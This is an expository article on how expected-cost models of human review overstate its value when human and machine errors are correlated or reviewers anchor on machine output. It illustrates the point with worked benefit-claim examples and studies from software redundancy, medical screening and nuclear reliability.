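# Anchoring and Correlated Errors: Why Expected-Cost Models Overstate the Value of Human Review

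## How expected-cost models value a human review

Organisations that automate decisions often keep people involved to correct the machine's mistakes. A welfare agency, hospital or bank rarely has enough staff to look at every case, so it has to choose which decisions a person will review. An expected-cost model is a way to make that choice by comparing the expected losses from the machine's errors with the expected losses from the reviewer's errors plus the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay. Engineers and computer scientists have worked on such models since at least 1970, and several new ones appeared in 2026.

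Every expected-cost model of human review includes an explicit or implicit estimate of how many machine errors the reviewer will correct. This estimate usually comes from the accuracy of people who do the task alone, and it can be too high for two reasons. First, people and machines may find the same cases hard, so their errors coincide more often than they would by chance (correlated errors). Second, the machine's answer may bias the reviewer's judgment towards it (anchoring). In the extreme form, automation bias, the reviewer accepts the output without checking it. How much either effect matters depends on the expected-cost calculation for a single review.

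### The value of reviewing one claim

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to grant or refuse claims, and a caseworker can review a claim before the decision goes out. Four rates describe the pair. The machine error rate, e, is the share of claims the software gets wrong. The unaided error rate, h, is the share the caseworker gets wrong without seeing the software's output. The catch rate, k, is the share of the claims the software gets wrong that the caseworker gets right. The wrongful override rate, w, is the share of the claims the software gets right that the caseworker gets wrong. An agency can find h by giving caseworkers a stack of old claims. To find k and w, it has to compare the caseworker's and the software's decisions on each claim, under the conditions in which the caseworker will work.

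Let L be the loss from one wrong decision and r the cost of one review, delay included. Without review the agency expects to lose eL per claim. With review, some software errors get past the caseworker, e(1 − k) of all claims, and the caseworker adds some new errors, (1 − e)w of all claims. The expected loss is then L[e(1 − k) + (1 − e)w] + r. Subtracting this from eL gives the value of review per claim:

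V = L[ek − (1 − e)w] − r

In a simple example, the software is wrong on 10% of claims and the caseworker, working alone, is wrong on 8%. The example assumes for now that the caseworker decides without seeing the output and errs equally often on the claims the software gets wrong and the claims it gets right. The catch rate k is then 92% and the override rate w is 8%. Out of 1,000 claims, the caseworker corrects 92 of the software's 100 errors but wrongly overrides 72 of its 900 correct decisions, so the agency makes 20 fewer wrong decisions. The gain is small because the override rate applies to nine times as many claims as the catch rate. If a wrong decision costs 500 dollars and a review costs 8 dollars, each review saves an average of 2 dollars after its own cost.

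Rearranging the formula shows that review saves money only when e exceeds (w + r/L)/(k + w). In the example this threshold is 9.6%, so review would lose money if the software were slightly more accurate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives nearly the same condition for deciding whether a person should check a field that software has read from a financial document. Review is worthwhile when the field's probability of being correct is below 1 − r_H − c/L, where c is the cost of review and r_H is the error rate after review. The term r_H combines the errors the reviewer missed with those the reviewer introduced. Treating it as a constant is safe only if the reviewer is right equally often whether the machine is right or wrong. If the reviewer relies on the machine's answer, r_H rises and falls with the machine's error rate, and the threshold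 changes with it. The paper lists correlated errors, queueing delay and errors introduced during review among the things a practical model may have to add.

A single loss L for every error is also a simplification. If a missed machine error costs L_m and a wrongful override costs L_w, the value of review becomes

V = L_m ek − L_w (1 − e)w − r

In a yes-or-no decision, the software's decision determines which loss a reviewer can prevent and which they can cause. When the software has granted a claim, a catch prevents an overpayment and a wrongful override denies money to someone entitled to it. When it has refused the claim, a catch restores the entitled person's benefit and a wrongful override creates an overpayment. An agency that cares more about one of these losses than the other therefore needs separate values of e, k and w for grants and refusals.

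Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts which days the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. In their main scenario, which they call illustrative, a missed warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm costs as much as three. If the reviewer is never wrong, a day the model predicts to be safe is worth reviewing when the chance of error exceeds 1%, while a day it predicts to be too warm is worth reviewing when that chance exceeds 33%. To model a fallible reviewer, they used the same accuracy for every referred day and assumed that the reviewer's errors do not depend on whether the day is actually too warm. They also proved that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. On their data, the reviewer had to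 be right about 93% of the time.

### What happens to the reviewer's decision

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer's decision is final. Offices also use reviewers in other ways, and the same four rates then lead to quite different estimates of the review's value.

Under deferral, the machine hands the case to a person, whose decision replaces its own, so both k and w count in full. If the reviewer never sees the machine's output, the final error rate is h, and the value of review simplifies to L(e − h) − r. This holds however much the machine's errors overlap with the reviewer's, because only the reviewer decides. But h has to be the reviewer's error rate on the cases handed over, which are often the hard ones.

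A reviewer can instead serve purely as a check. A wrong decision then gets through only if the machine and the reviewer both fail, so the final error rate is the joint failure rate, e(1 − k), and w is assumed to be zero. That assumption is reasonable where a reviewer must prove an objection before anything changes, say by pointing to the pay slip that contradicts the wage on the form. A mistaken objection then only wastes a few minutes. The assumption is much less reasonable where the reviewer just enters a different answer. A modeller who also assumes independent errors will set k equal to 1 − h, which makes the joint failure rate e times h. Correlated errors make the actual rate higher.

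Some organisations have the machine and the reviewer decide separately, accept the answer when they agree, and send disagreements to a third person. Let t be the share of disagreements that the third person settles wrongly. On a yes-or-no question, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in ek + (1 − e)w of cases. The third person reverses all but a share t of the wrongful overrides, but also rejects a share t of the reviewer's catches. Errors that the machine and the reviewer share never reach the third person, because an agreed mistake looks the same as an agreed right answer.

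The table shows each arrangement applied to the claims example, assuming all errors are independent. The third person settles 10% of disagreements wrongly and costs another 8 dollars per disagreement.

| Arrangement | Final error rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | Value per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | e | 100 | none |
| Reviewer's decision replaces the software's | e(1 − k) + (1 − e)w | 80 | 2 dollars |
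| Reviewer is a check | e(1 − k) | 8 | 38 dollars |
| Third person settles disagreements | e(1 − k) + t[ek + (1 − e)w] | 24 | 28 dollars |

If an agency budgets for a check but its caseworkers actually substitute their own judgement, it will value each review at nineteen times its real worth. This error comes from setting w to zero, and it would occur even without anchoring or correlated errors.

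### Models that give the human a fixed cost or a fixed error rate

The oldest of the standard models, from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, hardly mentions a human. It describes when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. The system computes a probability for each possible answer and rejects the case if the highest of them falls below a threshold. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated the rule and noted that the relative costs of an error and a rejection determine the best threshold. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should answer only when its highest probability is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the threshold is 80%.

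Chow's rule doesn't model what happens to a rejected case. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) pointed out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that the case may go to a human expert, but the rule includes the expert only as the cost of rejecting. Read as a model of review, it sets k to 1 and w to 0, with c standing for r/L. On a more generous reading, c includes some human error, but the amount has to be the same for every case, easy or hard.

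The rule performs well in other respects. On the Columbia River data, Yu and colleagues found that it cost 0.416 units a day, where one unit is the cost of a review, against 0.567 for their own more elaborate estimate of the model's risk of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derived the same threshold for a newer problem, deciding when an agent built on a language model should act and when it should ask a person: if a wrong action costs four times the person's labour, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. They took the person's recorded decision as the correct answer, so in their model the person cannot be wrong. An overconfident agent asks too rarely, regardless of the reviewer's quality, and in their tests the language models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

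Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, sought a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures, for instance in a plant or a vehicle. Their method uses the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm for each candidate, human or automatic. It also uses the prior probability of a failure and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, which are the same whichever candidate is chosen. Leaving the benefits aside, each candidate's expected loss is the probability of a failure times the miss rate times the cost of a miss, plus the probability of no failure times the false-alarm rate times the cost of a false alarm. The method selects the candidate with the smaller expected loss.

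This criterion applies to deferring the task as a whole. The human's error rates are h, with one fixed rate for each type of error. Neither k nor w appears, because the criterion doesn't include the human's error rate given that the machine has failed. Choosing between two candidates who will each work alone doesn't require that rate. The problem arises when an organisation applies fixed error rates like h to a person and a machine working on the same case.

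An earlier analysis of alarms, *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled an automatic monitor and a person judging the same case. The monitor alerts the person, who looks at the data and confirms or dismisses the alarm. The two watch "partially correlated noisy channels", so what misleads one will sometimes mislead the other. Performance depended heavily on how the person's monitoring strategy fitted with the alarm's threshold, and the best threshold for the alarm alone was not the best for the pair. Correlation has therefore been in the literature for a long time, and the simpler cost models leave it out by choice.

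### Models in which human error varies with the case

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single error rate with errors that vary by case. It divides the cases into a set that the algorithm handles alone and a set that people handle. The algorithm's error on case x is g(x), and the human error is f(x, n) when people spend n units of effort on the case. The aim is to minimise the sum of g(x) over the automated cases plus the sum of f(x, n) over the others, within a budget of human effort. A unit of effort can be a stretch of time or one more doctor's opinion.

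They tried this on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. They treated the grade that several doctors agreed on after discussion as correct. Individual doctors were wrong on roughly 5.5% of the images, the algorithm alone on 4%, and the best division of labour between them on about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from the roughly 5% of images on which doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm. The rest came because each image left to the algorithm freed a doctor's reading for a harder image, which a majority of several doctors could then decide.

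That result comes from a simulation that draws at random from grades doctors had already given independently of one another. It therefore describes doctors who never see the algorithm's answer. Raghu and colleagues wrote that seeing the prediction will affect the human error rate, and that how people will combine it with their own view is hard to model in advance. In an appendix, they mentioned avoiding bias in the doctors as a reason to hide the algorithm's decision on cases where its prediction is uncertain.

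The same appendix covers the case where the algorithm's grade is available for every image, and a mixture of automation and human effort still came out best. But that run reuses the doctors' old grades and counts the algorithm's grade as another vote, so seeing the algorithm's grade never changes a doctor's judgement. With two doctors and the algorithm voting, this amounts to the third-person arrangement, since the second doctor matters only when the first disagrees with the algorithm. The result supports adding the algorithm's vote to independent human votes, but provides little evidence about showing doctors the algorithm's answer before they vote.

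A separate line of work trains the machine to account for the human's performance. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called this learning to defer. Their model either predicts or passes the case to a human. If it passes the case on, the system incurs the human's loss on that case. The human may also have evidence about the case that the machine lacks. The paper's example is a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising non-pigmented tumours. Chow's approach would send such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the detector should make the prediction despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues proved that Chow-style rejection is the special case in which the human's loss is constant, as it would be for someone who never errs.

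Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, stated the ideal rule exactly. When all errors cost the same and the expert's time is free, the machine should defer on case x if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer, given what the machine can observe about x. In the notation of the claims example, e and h become functions of the case, and the case goes to the expert when h(x) ≤ e(x). A charge for the expert's time is easy to add. Their main contribution was a training objective that leads to this rule given enough data. Each training example contains a case, the correct answer and the expert's decision.

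A learning-to-defer model permits correlated errors. If expert and machine both do badly on some recognisable type of claim, h(x) and e(x) are both high for those claims, and the rule does not credit the expert with accuracy achieved on other claims. Training can also reduce the overlap between their errors. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's illustrations, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, so a simple classifier does best by ignoring that group and learning the smaller one. The objection that expected-cost models assume independent errors is fair for models with a fixed catch rate of 1 − h, but it mostly does not apply to learning to defer.

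The weak point is the assumption that experts will decide the same way once the system is running as they did in the training data, where they usually worked without the machine's output. Madras and colleagues described the human as "a fixed, unknown black-box" to which the machine adapts during training. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes the arrangement as a mutually exclusive choice in which either the model or the expert predicts. If reviewers then see the model's answer beside the claim, the recorded h(x) no longer describes how they decide. Even without seeing the answer, they may infer something from the fact that the machine passed the case on. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) cites several experiments in which people working with AI were highly impressionable.

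An expected-cost model can use a better estimate of a reviewer's error rate. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a version for fraud detection with unequal error costs and limits on how many cases each analyst can take. Its estimate of an analyst's accuracy can include any extra information the analyst sees, such as the fraud model's score, so the predicted error rate can change with that information. To use this option, an organisation needs records of decisions that analysts made with the score in view. Alves and colleagues tested the method on nine synthetic analysts because large datasets with several people's decisions are scarce and expensive to make.

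### A current model with fixed correction rates

Applied models can be much simpler. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits. One way to reduce errors is to have an experienced staff member check a caseworker's determination before benefits are paid. The simulation compares three ways of directing these checks. A statistical model can rank cases by risk, a language model can flag particular discrepancies in the file, or the agency can combine the two. The caseworker makes the first decision, and the AI only points the reviewer to possible errors. The value formula still applies if e is the caseworker's error rate.

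The model represents the reviewer with a few constants. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in that part. Checking an AI flag takes five minutes and, if the flagged error is real, has an 80% chance of correcting it. The AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and 80% of its flags point to real errors. A reviewer who checks every flag therefore has a 64% chance of correcting any given visible error.

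These constants largely determine the model's results. A reviewer's hour costs the state 30 dollars after federal reimbursement, so a flag check costs 2.50 dollars. It yields 0.64 corrections on average, or about 3.90 dollars per correction. An ordinary check costs 5 dollars and can succeed only if there is an error to find. If one part in ten contained an error, each correction would cost 100 dollars. This difference helps explain why, at the median, review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined approach where both reached the target. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below that threshold.

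This reviewer is a check in the strict sense. A false flag takes five minutes to review and never leads to a wrong correction, so w is zero, and correcting one error doesn't change the chance of correcting another. Chohlas-Wood varied many of the inputs. Combined review brought 24 jurisdictions below the line when reviewers corrected 60% of real flagged errors instead of 80%, and all 27 when they corrected every one. But Chohlas-Wood always assumed that reviewers never turn a correct determination into a wrong one, and that the chance of correction doesn't depend on how hard the error is to see. In the main version of combined review, reviewers also don't search flagged cases for other errors, so the catch rate for errors the AI missed in those cases is zero. The 80% is an assumption, and Chohlas-Wood called for pilots to measure how accurately and quickly reviewers resolve flags in their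 normal workflow.

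## How errors shared by human and machine lower the catch rate

A caseworker who gets 8% of all claims wrong may get far more than 8% wrong among the claims that the software gets wrong. A payslip that caused the software's error may well mislead the caseworker too. The catch rate then falls below 92%, even if the caseworker never sees the software's answer. How far it falls depends on the joint failure rate, the share of all cases on which both are wrong.

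### The joint failure rate

Give the machine a score of 1 on every case it gets wrong and 0 on every case it gets right, and score the reviewer, working alone, in the same way. The machine's average score is e and the reviewer's is h. Multiplying the two scores case by case gives 1 only where both are wrong, so the average of these products is the joint failure rate, J. If the errors are independent, J equals e times h. Any difference between J and eh is the covariance of the two records. Phi is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which for records made of ones and zeros are √(e(1 − e)) and √(h(1 − h)). It follows that

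J = eh + phi × √(e(1 − e)h(1 − h))

Since J is also e(1 − k), the catch rate is

k = 1 − J/e = 1 − h − phi × √((1 − e)h(1 − h)/e)

The reviewer is wrong on a share h of all cases, and the reviewer and machine are both wrong on a share J. The reviewer's other errors, a share h − J, are on cases the machine gets right, so the wrongful override rate is w = (h − J)/(1 − e). In the table, machine and reviewer each err on 10% of cases.

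| Phi | Joint failure rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

When the correlation between human and machine errors (phi) is 0.4, both are wrong in nearly five times as many cases as they would be if their errors were independent, and the reviewer catches just over half of the machine's errors.

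An organisation that replaces its machine needs to measure J again, because it can't safely carry phi over from the old one. If it replaces the machine in the table with one that errs on 2% of cases and keeps using a phi of 0.4, the formula gives a catch rate of 6%. That is only just possible arithmetically, because phi can't exceed about 0.43 with these error rates. Joint failures can't outnumber the errors of the more accurate party, so phi can reach 1 only when the two error rates are equal.

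### Why separate judgements still fail together

Phi measures how much the errors overlap but does not show why. One explanation is that some cases are harder than others for both reviewer and machine, which can make their errors overlap even if the two have no contact.

Suppose that 80% of cases are easy, and that on these the machine errs 2% of the time and the reviewer 4%. On the other 20%, both err 30% of the time. Within each group, their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, the machine gets 16 easy ones and 60 hard ones wrong. The reviewer misses 4% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, or about 19 in all, so the joint failure rate is 1.9%. A modeller who knew only the average error rates, 7.6% for the machine and 9.2% for the reviewer, would multiply them and expect 0.7%. The modeller would also expect the reviewer to catch 91% of the machine's errors, but the actual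 catch rate is 75%, even though the correlation between machine and reviewer errors (phi) is only 0.15.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the computer acts on the majority's output. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², so on any single input their failures are independent. But averaging over all inputs gives

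J = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. When one coin lands tails, the second condition is more likely to hold, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. Similarly, a machine error is evidence that the case is hard, and the reviewer is more likely to get a hard case wrong.

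Shared errors can lower the catch rate even when errors are rare, because the effect depends on how unevenly the errors are spread across cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which all failures occur on four rare inputs that together make up 1% of use. The average program fails on 0.58% of runs. Two independently written programs both fail on 0.37% of runs, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. A second program would therefore avoid only 36% of the first one's failures.

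Adding more programs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, single programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because some inputs in the example are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. If an input causes more than half of programs to fail, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. An agency that refers its hardest claims to larger panels of similar caseworkers would face the same limit.

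A person and a machine are not two draws from one population, however. Littlewood and Miller generalised the result in 1989 to two methods with different difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

J = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

This applies to human review if the machine is A and the reviewer is B. In the example with easy and hard cases, the covariance is 1.2 percentage points, which is the whole gap between 0.7% and 1.9%. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the reviewer did best on the cases the machine most often gets wrong, the catch rate would be higher than 1 − h. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from one programming experiment and a negative one in another. Littlewood and colleagues described the negative case as rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative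 correlation in a real application.

The covariance is also zero if difficulty is constant for just the human or just the machine. This is the best theoretical defence of the independence assumption, since it requires no assumption about the other. It would apply to a reviewer who made only slips, such as ticking the wrong box, and was equally likely to make them on any claim.

Agencies often know the machine's error rate for each type of case but have only one overall figure for the reviewers. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) addresses the same problem for a nuclear reactor's protection system and derives a worst case. Applied to review, the method assigns as many of the reviewers' errors as possible to the type of case on which the machine is worst, then moves to the next worst type until no errors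 are left. In the example, all of the reviewer's errors fit into the hard fifth of cases, where the reviewer would then be wrong 46% of the time. The joint failure rate would be 2.8% and the catch rate 64%. This catch rate is a lower limit only if human and machine errors are independent within each type. If a type mixes easy and hard cases, the catch rate could be lower.

### Tests on independently written programs

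The first large test of whether errors are independent used software. In an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran the 27 finished programs on the same million inputs and checked the outputs against those of a separate, heavily tested program.

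Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed more than once in a thousand runs. Yet there were 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of such inputs if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder than others, or that common mistakes might be the most likely to survive testing. They limited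 their conclusion to this application. Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses.

The second program still helps when errors overlap. Littlewood and colleagues noted that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which each program failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was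 to compute the circle passing through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Even so, a vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of voting across a wider range of tasks. They had 12 language models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when a single model had written all three.

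These experiments compare programs with other programs. They are strong evidence that separate work can still produce shared errors, but the overlap between a person and a machine could be larger or smaller than the overlap between two programs, and has to be measured directly.

### When shared errors change the value of review

Correlated errors always lower the catch rate, but they do not always lower the value of review. The catches, ek, are the machine's errors minus the shared ones, e − J. The wrongful overrides, (1 − e)w, are the reviewer's errors minus the shared ones, h − J. Substituting both into the value formula makes J cancel:

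V = L[(e − J) − (h − J)] − r = L(e − h) − r

Each error the caseworker shares with the software means one fewer catch but also one fewer wrongful override. With the software wrong on 10% of claims and the caseworker on 8%, raising the error correlation, phi, from 0 to 0.4 reduces catches per 1,000 claims from 92 to 59 and wrongful overrides from 72 to 39. In both cases, the agency makes 20 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 claims than it would by following the software alone.

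An objection to an expected-cost model on the grounds of correlated errors therefore fails if three conditions hold. The reviewer has the last word, both kinds of error cost the same, and h is the reviewer's error rate on the cases that the agency actually sends for review. (If the reviewer sees the machine's output, anchoring may change h itself, which is a separate problem.)

The first condition fails when the reviewer is only a check, or when a third person settles disagreements. The table repeats the three arrangements from the claims example, with the same costs, for independent errors and for errors correlated at a phi of 0.4.

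| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, phi = 0 | Wrong decisions, phi = 0.4 | Value per review, phi = 0 | Value, phi = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's decision replaces the software's | 80 | 80 | 2 dollars | 2 dollars |
| Reviewer is a check | 8 | 41 | 38 dollars | 22 dollars |
| Third person settles disagreements | 24 | 50 | 28 dollars | 16 dollars |

Shared errors reduce the value of a check the most. The check catches fewer wrong decisions, and because it had no wrongful overrides, a drop in those can't offset the loss. Review is still worth paying for here, but five times as many wrong decisions get through as the agency would expect.

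J also doesn't cancel when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If a missed machine error costs L_m and a wrongful override costs L_w, the value of review is L_m(e − J) − L_w(h − J) − r, so each shared error lowers that value by L_m − L_w. At the same error rates, if a missed error costs 1,000 dollars, a wrongful override 100 dollars and a review 8 dollars, raising phi from 0 to 0.4 lowers the value of a review from about 77 dollars to about 47. If a wrongful override costs more than a missed error, correlation raises the value of review, because a reviewer who shares the machine's errors overturns fewer of its correct decisions.

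The third condition fails because most systems send the reviewer the cases on which the machine is least confident, not a random sample. In the example where a fifth of cases are hard, suppose the machine defers exactly those cases. It would have been wrong on 30% of them. A modeller who applies the reviewer's average error rate of 9.2% expects deferral to reduce errors by about 21 per hundred deferred cases. But the reviewer is also wrong on 30% of these cases, so deferral does not reduce errors at all. If an error costs 500 dollars and a review costs 8 dollars, the modeller expects a gain of 96 dollars per deferred case, but the agency loses 8 dollars.

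The same reviewer would be useful as a check on the same cases, because the only errors left would be the 9 in every hundred cases that both get wrong. The check prevents 21 errors, whereas a modeller using the average rate would have predicted 27. A second opinion can therefore help most on hard cases, provided there is some way to tell which opinion is right.

Learning to defer avoids this mistake in principle. An agency without a model trained this way can largely avoid it by testing its reviewers on a sample of the cases that the machine would defer.

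### A radiologist with a computer aid

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, extended this reasoning from software to a person working with a machine. They studied breast cancer screening in which software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. They considered only patients who have cancer, so the only possible wrong decision is not to recall the patient. The software fails if it marks none of the features that indicate the cancer.

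They first modelled the intended procedure, in which the reader examines the film alone and then looks at the software's marks. A relevant feature goes unnoticed only if both the reader and the software miss it. As in Littlewood and Miller's formula, the probability of this is the product of their two failure rates plus the covariance between them. If the feature is noticed, the reader must still judge it correctly, without the software's help.

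Strigini and colleagues doubted that this model could be used with confidence. Readers may not notice features and judge them in separate steps, which makes the two error rates hard to measure. Readers also may not examine the film first, and they may judge a feature differently if the software found it than if they found it themselves.

Their second model makes no assumption about how the software affects the reader. It uses only the software's failure rate and the reader's error rates when the software has failed and when it has succeeded. In the notation of the claims example, these are e, 1 − k and w, and the reader misses a share e(1 − k) + (1 − e)w of cancers. Since all three rates depend on the type of case, the model calculates this share for each type and weights the results by how common the types are. Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with invented but realistic numbers.

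| Type of cancer | Software fails (e) | Reader misses it when the software fails (1 − k) | Reader misses it when the software succeeds (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 41% | 90% | 40% |

In the example, difficult cancers make up 20% of those in a clinical trial and 10% of those in everyday practice. The reader misses 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in practice. The overall catch rate rises from 39% to 54%, although neither the reader nor the software is any better at any type of case. A catch rate measured on one mix of cases therefore needs reweighting before anyone uses it on another.

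The model also shows which improvements to the software are worth making. If the software failed a tenth as often on easy cancers, the share missed in practice would fall only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are nine times rarer, would lower it to 17.1%. The benefit depends on the difference between the reader's two error rates, (1 − k) − w, which Strigini and colleagues called t. It is 4 percentage points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones. If t is small, the reader does about as well whether the software succeeds or fails, so better software changes little.

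A large t is harder to interpret. The software's failure may have influenced the reader, for instance by drawing attention away from an unmarked feature. Or, without any influence, the type may include easier cancers that the reader and the software both tend to find and harder ones that both tend to miss. Strigini and colleagues pointed out that the data might not distinguish these explanations. The same ambiguity affects any low catch rate measured while reviewers can see the machine's output. Hiding the output would remove the influence but not the shared difficulty.

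### Dependence levels for a second checker

Adding another check has the same problem. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved a counterpart of Eckhardt and Lee's result for inspecting one product twice. If the same procedure is used twice, the share of faults that escapes both inspections is at least the square of the share that escapes one, because the first tends to leave the hard faults, which the second is also likely to miss. Two different procedures can miss fewer faults than independence would predict if each tends to catch the faults that the other tends to miss.

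Nuclear engineers have allowed for such dependence since the 1980s. Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, which estimates how often people in a plant will make mistakes. For two human actions in sequence, an analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, based on factors such as how close together the actions are in time and place. If the second action would fail with probability h on its own, its probability of failure after the first has failed is a + (1 − a)h, where a is the degree of dependence. A checker's catch rate is therefore (1 − a)(1 − h). The last column of the table applies this formula to a checker who errs on 10% of cases when working alone.

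| Level of dependence | a | Chance that the checker also fails | Catch rate if h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | h | 90% |
| Low | 5% | (1 + 19h)/20 | 86% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | (1 + 6h)/7 | 77% |
| High | 50% | (1 + h)/2 | 45% |
| Complete | 100% | 1 | 0% |

When the first person and the checker have the same error rate, a equals phi, so the phi of 0.4 used above would fall between moderate and high dependence. Unlike phi, a directly limits the catch rate at any pair of error rates, to 1 − a, however good the checker is. At low dependence, a checker who errs once in 1,000 cases when working alone would still miss about 51 in every 1,000 of the first person's errors.

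These levels are useful for testing how sensitive a calculation is to dependence, but they are not measurements. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of a and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used the values unchanged for more than four decades. Later methods treat dependence in more detail. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* includes an adjustment for a second checker, and a model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes how a first failure changes the conditions for the next action.

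Yang and Park tried to estimate a, the degree of dependence, from the errors of students running a simulated reactor. For eight example pairs of actions, they obtained values from 20% to 100%. Each value rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. One operator performed both actions in succession, with no second person checking. The estimates also assume that the second action would fail only once in 1,000 attempts on its own, a standard figure from SPAR-H, although the first actions in these pairs failed in 6% to 33% of trials. For one pair, the estimate would fall from 25% to about 6% if the second action's failure rate on its own were really 20%.

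## Why people and machines fail on the same cases, and how often

Researchers can measure how much human and machine errors overlap by giving people and machines the same cases and comparing their mistakes. If the people answer without seeing the machine's output, anchoring cannot contribute to the overlap. Such comparisons have found correlations from almost zero to above 0.4. Some causes of error affect both the person and the machine on the same cases, while others affect only one.

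### Causes of shared errors

People and machines may fail on the same case because it doesn't contain enough evidence. Some breast cancers barely show on a mammogram, the X-ray used in screening, which gives both radiologists and programs little to go on. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test of a classifier that used only the overall texture and density of the image. Given one image with cancer and one normal image, the classifier ranked the cancer as more suspicious 65% of the time if radiologists had detected it, but only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, if they had missed it. Normal images can also be hard to read. *A Machine Learning Model Based on Global Mammographic Radiomic Features* (Siviengphanom, Brennan and colleagues, 2024) found that features of the image alone could predict which normal mammograms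 trainee radiologists misread most often.

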